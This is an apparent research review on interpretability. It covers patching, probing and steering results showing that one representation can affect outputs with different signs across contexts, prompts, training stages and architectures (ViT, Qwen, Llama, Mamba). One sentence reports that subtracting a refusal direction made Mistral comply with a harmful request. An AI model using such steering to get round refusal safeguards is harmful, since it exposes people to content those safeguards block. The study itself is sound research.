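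The ratio also depends on how a researcher groups the units. Suppose six units contribute +1 each and two contribute −1 each, for a net effect of 4. If the researcher treats each unit separately, the ratio is 16/8 = 2, which indicates reinforcement. If the researcher first sums the positive units and the negative units separately, the contributions are +6 and −2 and the ratio is 16/40 = 0.4. Both numbers are correct, so a reported ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how the units were grouped.

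When contributions partly cancel, activation patching can change the output more by copying one part of a representation than by copying all of it. Suppose a researcher copies only h₁ into network A from a run in which *s* is one unit higher. The output rises by 0.75, although copying both units would raise it by only 0.5. Copying only h₂ lowers the output by 0.25, so anyone who tested only that unit would get the sign of the effect of *s* wrong. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves more generally that, to first order, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole, so one part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

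Methods that train a direction to have as large an effect as possible tend to pick out parts of a representation whose effect the other parts partly cancel. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested on film reviews, patching one trained direction of the final state moved the output three times as far as patching the whole state. Across their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from rewarding larger effects to matching the effect the network produces. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the network relies heavily on the property.

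### Ways in which use can differ

Two readouts can differ in ways other than sign. The table compares the first fan with other devices that receive the same *h*, the room's temperature minus 20. The room starts at 22 °C, and the last two columns show how each device's power changes when *h* rises by 1 or by 10.

| Difference from the first fan | Device and its power | *h* + 1 | *h* + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
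| None | The first fan: *h* | +1 | +10 |
| No effect | Lights: 0 × *h* | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker effect | A small fan: 0.1 × *h* | +0.1 | +1 |
| Opposite sign | A heater: −*h* | −1 | −10 |
| Sign depends on context | A blower for cool air in summer (*h*) and warm air in winter (−*h*) | +1 or −1 | +10 or −10 |
| Threshold blocks the effect | A fan that starts at 25 °C: max(0, *h* − 5) | 0 | +7 |
| Effect on another output | A fan at constant speed with a temperature display | 0 | 0 |

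A small intervention doesn't change the power of the lights, the 25-degree fan or the constant-speed fan. A larger one reveals the 25-degree fan's threshold, because its power stays flat and then climbs. Recording every output identifies the constant-speed fan, because the display changes while the fan's speed does not. Concluding that there is "no effect" requires large changes in both directions, in every context, that leave all the outputs unchanged, and the conclusion always applies only to the range tested.

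A property can also have no net effect, either because the hidden unit contributes nothing, as in the lights network, or because contributions cancel exactly, as in network C, where both units respond to *s*. Changing one unit at a time distinguishes the two cases, since either unit of network C moves the output by itself. Ablating a unit can remove the cancellation. Setting h₂ to zero in network C leaves 0.5h₁ = 0.5s + 0.5t, so *s* now has an effect that it did not have in the intact network. Shu also gives an example of the first case in a trained vision transformer that classifies images from a single summary token. Editing the other tokens at the last layer did not change the output at all for any of 1,024 images.

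The blower would look like the lights in an average over the whole year, because its effects in summer and winter cancel. Separating the results by season shows that the blower's effect changes sign, while the heater's keeps the same sign all year. Shu found a reversal like the blower's in Qwen2.5 when the prompt changed. The sign can also depend on the value of *h* itself. For example, an appliance that cools warm rooms and heats cold ones might draw |*h*| units of power, so one more degree raises its consumption at 25 °C and lowers it at 15 °C. A researcher has to vary the starting temperature to detect this reversal.

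A weaker effect has the same sign and is smaller at every strength of intervention, but the two effects must be measured on a common scale. Suppose a fan's hidden unit represents tenths of a degree and has a weight of 0.1. Raising this unit by 1 changes the power by only 0.1, as in the small fan, but a change of one full degree still changes the power by 1. To compare the sizes of two effects, a researcher should therefore change the *property* by the same amount in both networks, which may mean changing their hidden units by different amounts.

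### A feature behind a threshold

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied the threshold case in small autoencoders, networks trained to compress their input and then reconstruct it. They knew exactly how each feature entered the hidden state. The input had 16 features, each present with a probability of 0.1, and the hidden state had four dimensions. Each output was a weighted sum of the hidden state plus a constant (the bias), passed through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

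They trained 1,500 such networks with different angles between the encoding directions of two features, A and B. In 100 of them, the directions were exactly opposite, so the pair's contribution to the hidden state depended only on B's magnitude minus A's. They first trained these networks to reconstruct their inputs, then trained them further with a penalty on B's output. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the representation was the same before and after suppression and only the readout could change.

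B's output fell almost to zero. Samanta and colleagues measured how well the output still detected B using the AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher output than a random input without it. The suppressed networks averaged 0.505, where 0.5 is chance. Suppression had pushed B's score just before the ReLU below zero, but B still had a positive signed effect on that score in all 100 networks.

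Suppose B raises the score by 0.5 per unit of magnitude, A lowers it by the same amount, and suppression has left a bias of −0.8. With a magnitude of 0.6, B alone gives a score of 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and A alone gives −0.3 − 0.8 = −1.1. The ReLU turns both into 0, so the output doesn't show the difference between them. If the bias returns to 0, the scores are 0.3 for B and −0.3 for A, and the outputs are 0.3 and 0.

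Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value also makes the output larger, but the output is then highest for A, the wrong feature. It is 1.1 for A, 0.5 for B, and 0.8 for an input with no features.

Samanta and colleagues made both changes in the 100 networks. For the bias, they restored the value they had saved before suppression.

| Readout | AUROC on ordinary mixed inputs | AUROC for B alone against A alone |
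|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.505 | 0.503 |
| Bias restored | 0.815 | 0.946 |
| Absolute value | 0.159 | 0.000 |

The absolute-value patch itself reverses the relation between B and the output, so testing it can lead to wrong conclusions about the suppressed network. A researcher who tested only inputs containing B would see a larger output and might wrongly conclude that detection had recovered. Testing inputs without B as well might lead to the equally wrong conclusion that the network uses B with the opposite sign. Changing the bias moves every score by the same amount, so it can separate scores that the ReLU had merged at zero but never reorder them. This helps distinguish a blocked effect from an opposite one, because if B had lowered its own score, B alone would still have scored below A alone with any bias.

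The recovery was only partial, with the restored output detecting 35.5% of the inputs containing B at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms. Some errors were unavoidable because the features shared an axis. An input with A at 0.3 and no B has the same value on that axis as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no readout can be right about both. Restoring the bias gave an average AUROC between 0.81 and 0.82 at all 15 angles, so the effect did not require opposite directions.

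The training objective did not require a threshold either. It still included B's reconstruction error alongside the penalty, and the sum of the two is smallest when the output is a seventeenth of B's true magnitude. Dividing the best reconstructing readout by 17 would therefore have minimised the objective without affecting detection. Training mostly produced a blocked effect instead of this weaker one. With GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, the typical output fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC fell only from 0.853 to 0.851, so the output still ranked its inputs almost as well as before.

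Restoring the bias was much less effective when training could change more of the network. With an extra trainable layer between the encoder and the output, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. With a trainable encoder, the length of B's encoding direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias left detection at chance. In that case, training had changed the encoding as well as the readout.

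To find out why the encoding shrank, Samanta and colleagues took 30 of the suppressed networks, unfroze their encoders and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's direction shrank to 0.0025 even though B's own output was excluded from training. When they repeated this with B absent from every input, the direction kept its full length. B carried no information about the other features, so encoding it in the shared hidden state only interfered with their reconstruction, and training reduced that interference.

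Even then, some information about B survived. A linear probe on the hidden state scored 0.508, close to chance, while a more flexible probe built from decision trees reached 0.718. Adding a little noise to the hidden state reduced the decision-tree probe to chance too. The networks were small and their inputs synthetic, and Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models lose or hide information in the same way.

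## One representation, several readouts within a single model

It is simplest to look for a change in how a representation is used within a single trained network. Because the weights are fixed, different training can't explain a difference in how a property affects the output, and the researcher doesn't need a map that aligns one network's representations with another's. A difference in the hidden state could still explain it, so the strongest tests keep the hidden state fixed too.

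### Editing the background of a photograph

Shu tested image classifiers and two small language models. For the classifiers, he blended a natural texture into the background of bird photographs at 5% strength, leaving every pixel of the bird unchanged. The background should matter little for naming the species, so the added texture is a good way to test what information a network keeps and what it uses.

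He first tested whether the background edit left a recognisable trace throughout a layer or only in a few units. Before looking at any outputs, he divided the layer's units into four blocks. For each texture, he subtracted the average response on a set of development images, which left the part of the response peculiar to each photograph. He summarised that part with 16 numbers and estimated them twice, once from a single block and once from the other three. If the blocks carry the same information, the two estimates should agree better for the same photograph than for two different photographs with the same texture.

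They did for every block. On 1,024 new images, the cosine between the estimates was higher for the same photograph by 0.555 to 0.595 in a middle layer of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, by 0.397 to 0.422 in a later layer of that network, and by 0.874 to 0.884 in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Shu calls this "shared encoding".

The 16 numbers captured between 14% and 49% of the response's squared size, depending on the layer. Some of the agreement may also reflect the overall strength of each photograph's response, because subtracting an average puts strong and weak responses on opposite sides of zero. The test therefore shows that separate blocks carry overlapping information about the edit, but not that each block holds a full copy.

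A network can keep background information but rely on it less by letting contributions cancel at the output. In a ResNet-18 that identifies pet breeds, Shu split the final 512 channels by the sign of their weight on the predicted breed. The two groups' contributions partly cancelled when he edited the background (average interference ratio 0.906) and reinforced each other when he edited the animal (1.089). Both ratios are close to 1, so the cancellation was mild, and it occurred in 266 of 444 images.

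### Two outputs from one hidden state

Shu's cleanest test compares two outputs from the same run of ViT-B/16. One is the score for an American coot minus the score for a brambling, and the other is the score for a black swan minus the score for a ruffed grouse. The network computes all four scores from the same hidden state, so the encoding is identical for both outputs.

Shu used the development images to select two groups of 384 units from one layer. Group A opposed the background edit's effect on the coot output, and group B opposed its effect on the swan output. He then damped one group at a time on 264 new images, reducing the edit's effect on that group's activations by 10%. The table gives the resulting change in the *size* of the edit's effect on the outputs, in hundred-thousandths of a logit (a raw score before the network converts it to a probability).

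| Damped group | Coot minus brambling | Black swan minus ruffed grouse |
|---|---|---|
| A | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| B | −7.64 | +40.50 |

Damping group A increased the edit's effect on the coot output and reduced its effect on the swan output, and damping group B did the reverse. Shu combines these four results into one interaction of 78.30 × 10⁻⁵ logit, with a 95% interval from 64.73 × 10⁻⁵ to 91.92 × 10⁻⁵.

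This is a difference in each group's role relative to the rest of the network, which is a weaker result than a change in the sign of the group's own contribution. Suppose a group contributes −1 to both outputs, while the edit's total effect is +3 on the first and −3 on the second. Damping the group makes the first effect larger and the second smaller in size, although the group contributes the same amount to both. The table would look the same if the group's contribution had changed sign and the total effect had not.

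Different outputs put different weights on the same units, so some groups of units would be expected to play different roles for different outputs. The more informative result is that groups selected on one set of images kept their average roles on another. Still, each group showed both expected signs in fewer than half of the 264 images (97 for group A and 115 for group B), compared with about 66 if each sign were an independent coin flip.

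Shu had first looked only at groups of units with adjacent index numbers. In an earlier layer, the best opposing group of this kind had no clear effect on 1,024 images (+0.46, with an interval from −0.34 to 1.24). A group of units scattered across the same layer scored +30.86 on those images. Shu designed the second test after seeing the first one fail, so the scattered group's score of +29.68 on 264 held-out images is better evidence.

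A second test of this kind found a larger effect. Shu added a background direction to the middle layer of ResNet-18 and compared the scores of the same eight bird species in two ways, pairing each with a species from its own habitat or from a different one. Pairing across habitats increased the background's effect by 0.051 logits per unit of the added direction, after he subtracted the same comparison for random directions. The strength of the background's influence changed even though the hidden state and the list of classes stayed the same.

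Shu also compared four image networks by adding a background direction to each and grouping the contributions by their route through the later layers, such as through attention or around it. The interference ratio was 0.284 in ViT-B/16, which indicates strong cancellation. It was 1.113 in Swin-T, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows, so not all transformers cancel background information.

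It is much weaker evidence that the two networks use the background differently. Random directions scored 0.277 in ViT-B/16 and 0.992 in Swin-T, so the cancellation in ViT-B/16 was not specific to the background. Grouping ViT-B/16's contributions by depth instead of layer type also raised the ratio from 0.284 to 0.409.

### The same edit under two prompts

For the language models, Shu used prompts in which two named entities each have one of two attributes. He looked for a direction, *v*, that separates cases where the attributes match from cases where they differ. He estimated *v* from prompts with one query role (roughly, which entity the prompt asks about) and tested it on prompts with the other, using 256 new pairs of names. In both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, each of four separate blocks of the hidden state was enough on its own to rank the matching cases apart from the others without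 error, though each ranking was small, with two states of each kind per pair of names.

He then added 0.5*v* at the query token when the attributes matched and −0.5*v* when they differed. He did this with two presentations of the problem, which he calls Direct and Alias, and two pairs of answer words. The table shows the average effect over 52 pairs of names, in thousandths of a logit.

| Model | Answer words | Direct | Alias |
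|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | red, blue | +6.540 | −1.756 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | orange, purple | +6.263 | −3.513 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | red, blue | +2.368 | +2.214 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | orange, purple | +2.321 | +0.117 |

In Qwen2.5, the effect changed sign with the presentation for both pairs of words. In Llama-3.2, it stayed positive with red and blue, but with orange and purple it shrank until Shu could not distinguish it from zero. Qwen2.5 still did the task under the Alias prompts. With red and blue, it chose the right word 81.7% of the time, slightly more often than under the Direct prompts.

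The effect that reversed measures whether the edit shifts the answer according to which entity has which attribute and which entity the prompt asks about. It is the average of (*a* − *b*)*r*Δ*m*, where *a* and *b* are the two attributes, each coded as +1 or −1, *r* is the query role, coded in the same way, and Δ*m* is the change in the score difference between the two answer words. When the attributes match, *a* − *b* is zero and the case drops out. In every remaining case Shu added the same vector, −0.5*v*. If that vector had pushed every answer towards "blue" by the same amount, the positive and negative terms would have cancelled. Under the natural reading of the signs, the vector's conditional use changed between presentations, with the edit helping Qwen2.5 select the right entity's colour in one and hindering it in the other.

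The effects are also tiny. If a model is undecided between two words, a change of 0.00654 logits moves the probability by about 0.16 percentage points, and the reversed effect of −0.001756 moves it by about 0.04. Shu found larger effects when he swapped actual words in the prompt and damped selected attention heads. In Qwen2.5, damping two heads that supported the edit reduced its effect by 0.043 logits, and damping two that opposed it increased the effect by 0.018. But with his original edits, the heads kept their supporting or opposing roles under both presentations, so this is evidence that effects cancel within a readout, not that they reverse between prompts.

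Shu is an independent researcher working alone, and nobody seems to have replicated the results yet. But he chose units using one set of data and tested them on another, and he reports several failed tests. The averages are probably real for these models and prompts, but they do not yet show that large reversals are common.

### Two ways to give an answer

A much bigger gap can appear between the answer a probe reads from a language model's internal representations and the answer the model gives. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used 80 short causal problems whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe only on problems that agree with common sense, then applied it to the 80 that don't. The probe recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.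 The models' own yes/no answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time, and larger models did no better.

The next experiment kept the body of the problem but changed the answer format. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% when asked whether one event caused the other, and 98.8% when asked to choose between two options, A and B, with causal arrows pointing in opposite directions.

The two formats may need different information, so this may not be a case of one encoding with a good readout and a bad one. In the fictional world above, the arrow still runs from smoking to lung cancer, so knowing which event acts on which is enough to choose the arrow. Answering "Did smoking cause the cancer?" also requires knowing that smoking *prevents* it. Another of Ding and Zhang's results also suggests that the formats differ in this way. When they replaced yes and no with true and false, with Chinese words, or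 with A and B, the gap between probe and answer stayed at 59.5 percentage points or more. The letters therefore don't explain the near-perfect score, and the content of the options probably does.

The probe has a similar problem. Its labels are partly confounded with the format of the question, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, so they wrote six more sets of problems to separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's yes/no answers were both right on all six sets, so this stricter test supports the probe but leaves no gap between the two to explain. When they left two closely matched sets out of the probe's training data, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model still answered every problem in that set correctly.

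Interventions give mixed evidence on whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the direction that distinguishes causal questions from their reversed versions. Removing this direction near the model's output reduced the KL divergence between its output probabilities for the two versions by 96.3%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. This does not show that the direction favours the right answer, because KL divergence measures only how much the probabilities differ. Moving the model's internal state along the same direction changed yes/no accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

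Ding and Zhang took the 42 problems that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and replaced the last token's entire state at layer 27 with the state from a matched problem that agreed with common sense. Accuracy rose from 0 to 57.1%, well above the control in which they inserted a random hidden state. But 57.1% is 24 of 42, and coin flips would get about 21 right. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so the patch also replaces almost everything that determines the next word, and the patched model may have just given the matched problem's answer.

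These experiments show that answer format can greatly change a model's score, and that a low yes/no score does not establish that the information is missing. They do not show that the model reads the same representation in both formats. To show that, a researcher would have to change the same activations under both formats and compare the effects on the model's answers.

### Before and after preference training

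Training can also change a model's output on a subject while leaving much of its internal information in place. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained only to predict text, with the Instruct version. Developers had trained the Instruct version further to follow instructions, partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer.

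Earlier work on the Instruct model had used a linear probe, trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, to find a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam used that direction to score both models on 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics, science or history. The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 and the Instruct model's from −0.011 to 0.388. The base model often continued the sentences in a partisan voice, while the Instruct model gave balanced summaries. For example, the base model completed a sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation as if it were the organisation itself, and the Instruct model described the organisation from outside.

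Tam also steered both models with individual features from a sparse autoencoder. On a sentence about diversity programmes in government, adding a feature for attacks on President Biden made the base model call the programmes a joke. With the same feature added, the Instruct model described what the programmes were designed to do. Tam concludes that RLHF cut the causal connection between partisan information and the model's text while leaving the information intact.

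The steering results fit a change in readout, but "cut" is too strong. Tam cites the earlier study, in which amplifying the *full* partisan direction did change the Instruct model's political stance. Single features have a much weaker effect. At the highest strength, adding the Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, while adding the full direction moved it by 12. A model could fail to respond to the smaller change and still respond to the larger one.

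The evidence also does not establish that the encoding stayed the same. The probe learned its direction from the Instruct model alone, and Tam cautions that the base model's scores along it may not measure partisanship. Five features with recognisable political content were sometimes active in the base model but inactive on all 84 sentences in the Instruct model. The Instruct model may therefore represent these sentences differently, as well as use the representation differently. The added vectors moved the partisan score equally in both models, but they would have done so whatever the networks did with them, because the score is a weighted sum and adding the same vector always changes it by the same amount.

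### When the useful direction depends on context

Steering results such as Tam's depend on choosing a direction that matters at the moment of intervention. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small added vector into three factors that explain why one direction can work in one context and fail in another. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of words associated with it. The change in that probability is approximately

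σₚ(J**v**) × σₚ(**r**) × Corrₚ(**r**, J**v**).

Here **v** is the added vector, J**v** is the resulting change in the scores of all possible next words, and **r** is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The subscript *p* means each word counts in proportion to its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is the spread of the changes in score. If all the scores rise equally, the probabilities do not change and capacity is zero. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept already is. If its words have a total probability of *q*, responsiveness is √(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 0.5 when *q* is 50% and about 0.1 when *q* is 1%. The third, alignment, is the correlation between whether a word expresses the concept and how much its score rises. Capacity and responsiveness are never negative, so in this approximation alignment alone determines the sign of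 the effect.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each context, they calculated the direction that would best promote a concept there. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. They became more similar in later layers, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. When they applied one context's best direction in another context, it reached at most 40% of the alignment of the second context's own best direction.

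The concept's encoding may change less than these directions do. Shafran and Geva calculated the directions from the sensitivity of the output, so the directions describe the readout at each state. A concept could lie along one stable direction while other directions became more or less effective at producing its words.

In 16,000 passages, they also added a fixed direction for each concept, calculated as the average difference between states on text with and without the concept. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the direction suppress the concept it was meant to promote. Some reversals were expected in the low-alignment group, because alignment is the only factor in the formula that can be negative. The new finding is that full-sized interventions followed the prediction for small changes. The experiment is evidence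 that the sign of a direction's effect depends on context, though the hidden state also differed between passages.

Even within one prompt, where a direction is added can matter more than what it represents. In one example, a model reads that box A is blue and box B is green, then has to complete a sentence about the colour of box A. Adding a "green" direction at the earlier word "green" had 3.2 times the estimated effect on the probability of answering "green" as adding it at the end of the prompt. Alignment was 0.88 at the earlier word and 0.14 at the end.

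*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method for finding directions that tend to make a model say a particular word, either immediately or later. The method averages the output's sensitivity over 1,000 prompts to separate this general tendency from whatever the model is doing with the concept in any one prompt. The average helps identify what a model tends to mention, but it can hide cases where the model uses the same concept in opposite ways in different contexts.

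A feature can also encode the symbol that specifies a behaviour without directly producing the behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a chat model on instructions that contain numerical personality settings, such as "neuroticism 0.9". A feature that rises with this number may encode only the number's size, even though it appears to control neuroticism, and it might respond in the same way to a test score of 0.9. In that case, amplifying the feature would not make the replies more anxious, but amplifying a direction found by comparing anxious and calm text could.

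The number may still matter to the behaviour. Later layers may convert it into a representation of anxiety, which affects the choice of words. Steering the number feature after this conversion would do nothing, and steering it beforehand might fail if other features also carry the number. A failed intervention therefore shows only that steering the feature at that point in the model doesn't change the behaviour, and the model may still use the number at an earlier step.

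### When a new prompt changes the hidden state

Comparisons between prompts face the objection that a new prompt can change the encoding as well as the readout.

Shu added the same vector, *v*, to different internal states in the Direct and Alias prompts. Under the Alias prompts, *v* may no longer have separated matching from different attributes. The edit would then have had a different meaning, and its reversed effect would not be evidence about use. Alternatively, *v* may have kept its meaning while other parts of the state, which carried information about the presentation, changed its effect. Only this second possibility is a difference in deployment regime. Shu's test of *v* across query roles makes it more plausible but does not settle the question, because the reversal came from changing the presentation. He also notes that this change altered the prompt's wording and length and the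 position of the question, and he does not attribute the reversal to any one local change in the readout.

His image experiments avoid the objection because each comparison uses outputs from a single run, and therefore a single hidden state. This is true of both the coot and swan outputs and the two pairings of the bird species. Tam's comparison keeps the prompt fixed but changes the weights, which can alter the hidden state just as much as changing the prompt. Shafran and Geva deliberately varied the context, so their results show how the effect of a direction depends on the whole state but cannot isolate a change in readout.

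Language models offer another way to avoid the problem. A transformer's attention reaches only backwards in the text, so changing an instruction that follows a passage cannot affect the passage's activations at any layer. Every later token therefore reads from the same representation of the passage. This also holds for Ding and Zhang's answer formats wherever the answer slot follows the shared text. But they probed and patched the last token of the prompt, whose state can change with the format.

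Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, measured processing and production separately. They gave models from three families five yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a described situation makes sense. The instruction came before the text in one version and after it in another, and a third version replaced it with four solved examples. They then used linear probes to test whether the right answer could be recovered from the text's tokens and from the reply's tokens.

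Across the three versions, probe accuracy varied by at most ±0.7 percentage points on the text and ±2.2 on the reply. Accuracy on the reply also tracked the model's task performance much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.62 compared with −0.15 for the text. Performance fell when Waldis and colleagues blocked attention from the instruction to every later token, but changed little when they blocked it only to the tokens of the text. The instruction therefore seems to affect how these models produce an answer much more than how they encode the text they are judging.

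Stable probe accuracy does not prove that the text's representation stayed the same when the instruction came first, since two different representations can be equally easy to decode. If the text comes first, the model processes it before the instruction, so its representation is guaranteed to be the same. Text-first prompts are therefore a good setting for testing opposite use. Waldis and colleagues came close to such a test in one variation, where they swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" in the instruction. This affected the reply, while the information in the text's tokens stayed largely stable.

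If a model follows both instructions, the same grammatical sentence should make "yes" more likely under one and less likely under the other. Whether this counts as opposite use depends on the chosen output, because the effect on the word "yes" reverses while the effect on the judgement "grammatical" stays the same, as with the heater's relabelled output. To measure either effect directly, a researcher would have to change how the sentence's tokens represent its grammaticality, making the same change under both instructions.

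## The same information used differently by different architectures

A clear case of two architectures using the same representation in opposite ways must meet three conditions. First, two networks with different architectures are trained separately, each from its own random initialization. Second, a researcher shows that a representation in one network matches a representation in the other, using a map that does not depend on the output being compared. Third, the same change to the matched representation raises an output in one network and lowers the same output in the other. No published study seems to meet all three conditions, although one could easily be missed because this kind of result has no standard name.

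The chain rule also gives a reason to expect few such cases. At a complete cut, it makes the signed effect τ equal to the rate at which the output changes as the property changes in the input. Two networks that respond to the property in the same way must therefore have the same τ, whatever their architectures. Opposite signs can occur only if the networks behave differently, or if the matched representation is one of several routes from the property to the output.

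Another fan's network could have two hidden units that both hold the temperature minus 20, with output weights of −1 and +2. Warming the room by one degree raises the power by one unit, as in the first fan. But raising only the first hidden unit by one *lowers* the power by one, even though that unit holds the same value as the first fan's unit at every room temperature. A search for opposite use in two models that do the same job well should therefore test parts of the state, such as single heads or token positions, and check what the other parts do.

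The little evidence on whether a direction's effect has the same sign across model families mostly shows agreement. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026), a refusal direction rebuilt from other families had the expected effect on Mistral, which refused a harmful request when the direction was added and complied when it was subtracted. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer fails between some pairs of models whose representations align, but a failed transfer is not a sign reversal. Shu compared two architectures, Swin-T and ViT-B/16, but did not match a direction between them.

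### Boundary tokens in Mamba

Transformers often give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, even when it carries little information, a pattern called an attention sink. Because attention weights sum to one, a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it. Mamba has no such constraint, but Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, study a similar effect in Mamba, which they call a state sink. Each Mamba layer has a gate, Δ, that controls how strongly the current token writes into the state. A large Δ overwrites much of what the state held, while a small Δ lets it persist. Δ is unusually large at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that opens a text.

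In Mamba-1, every channel of a layer has its own gate. Mamba-2 groups the channels into heads, and all the channels in a head share one gate. Jiang and Zhang sorted Mamba-1's channels and Mamba-2's heads by the same rule, based on how far the gate's input rose above its usual level on four kinds of token, including the opening marker and newlines. A channel or head that passed a threshold for the opening marker alone counted as a specialist, and one that passed it for exactly two kinds of token counted as dual. Specialists made up 29.4% of the channels in Mamba-1 2.8B and 5.0% of the heads in Mamba-2 2.7B. Dual units made up 29.6% of the channels and 35.4% of the heads.

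They then silenced each group and measured the rise in the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right next token. One extra nat of loss means this probability has fallen to about 37% of what it was. As a control, they silenced random sets of the same size. In Mamba-1 2.8B, silencing the specialists raised the loss on the first eight tokens of Wikipedia texts by 2.13 nats more than silencing random channels did. The next table gives the same comparison for Mamba-2, with the Wikipedia result first in each cell and the result from the Pile, a mixed collection of text, second.

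| Model | Silenced heads | Extra loss just after the opening marker | Extra loss where the next token is a newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 1.3B | Specialists | +1.12, +1.11 | +3.11, +0.75 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | Dual | −0.40, −0.14 | −1.08, −0.21 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | Specialists | +1.84, +2.26 | +7.42, +1.57 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | Dual | +1.14, +1.00 | −5.79, +0.53 |

Both groups respond to the opening marker or to similar tokens, but only the specialists matter more than random heads in every cell. The negative numbers mean that silencing the dual heads did less damage than silencing random ones, not that the dual heads are used in the opposite way. If the random sets came only from heads outside the dual group, as the term "complement" suggests, each set for the 2.7B model contained more than half of the specialists on average, so it is not surprising that silencing those sets did more damage.

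The dual heads do more than detect boundaries. In one test, the models had to retrieve a detail from a text of 1,024 tokens. Mamba-2 2.7B succeeded in all 30 trials when intact, in 40% without its dual heads, and in none without its specialists.

Two further results are better evidence that the probe's signature does not identify the heads that do the computation. Jiang and Zhang chose a second set of heads by their highest gate activation, and it shared only 13 of 254 heads with the specialists. In the 2.7B model, silencing this second set raised the loss after the opening marker by 2.40 nats, compared with 1.70 for the specialists in the same test. They also changed the gate itself. In Mamba-2, removing the part of Δ that depends on the input changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Zeroing the gate had a much larger effect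 in Mamba-1, but it also removed a learned constant that the Mamba-2 intervention left in place, so the two results are not comparable.

Jiang and Zhang suspect the shared gate is responsible. If all the channels in a head must write with the same strength, it is harder for the head to specialise in one kind of boundary, and the work may spread over overlapping groups. Two controls fit this account. In the Pythia transformers, only 2% to 12% of the heads were dual, and silencing them changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. They also put Mamba-1's channels into random groups of up to 64. The shares of specialists and dual units both stayed near 30%, so larger units alone did not reproduce Mamba-2's pattern. But the average of 64 random channels is close to the average of the whole layer, so this test is weak evidence about channels that trained together under one gate. Jiang and Zhang acknowledge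 that head size, state size and training data also differ between the models.

The comparison meets the first condition, since Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 are different designs trained separately. It fails the second because there is no map between the models, and the similarity is weak even within Mamba-2. There, the dual heads' responses to the opening marker and to newlines have a cosine of 0.89 to 0.90, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for random heads. It also fails the third, because nothing in the experiment pushes an output in opposite directions.

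### Where a model keeps a rhyme

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second. They wanted to know whether the models choose a rhyme before starting the second line and, if so, whether the rhyme is held in the activations at the last word of the first line or at the newline after it.

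Linear probes on the newline could predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later on average. They did much better than probes that predicted eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, and in the largest model of each family they also beat probes on the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the advantage over first-token probes grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. However, the newline can attend to the word just before it, so its activations might contain information about the rhyme that the model doesn't use later.

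To test whether the model used the information, Ma and Rui copied activations from a run in which the line ended in "fear" into the run in which it ended in "fright". They counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results of patching all layers at one position, over five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
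|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% (77–91) | 67% (57–75) |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% (67–83) | 1% (0–5) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% (66–82) | 2% (1–7) |

These intervals treat all 100 completions as independent, so they are probably too narrow. For patches at a single layer, Ma and Rui instead resampled the five prompt pairs. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, the effect at the newline peaked at 63% in layer 33, with an interval from 48% to 78%. The effect at the last word fell sharply around layer 30, so the information that determines the rhyme seems to move from the last word to the newline. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the effect at the newline stayed near zero in every layer. A steering experiment with more data showed the same pattern.

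Most of this move in Gemma depends on five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When Ma and Rui changed only the information that passes from the rhyme word through these heads to the newline, 57% of the completions switched rhyme. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

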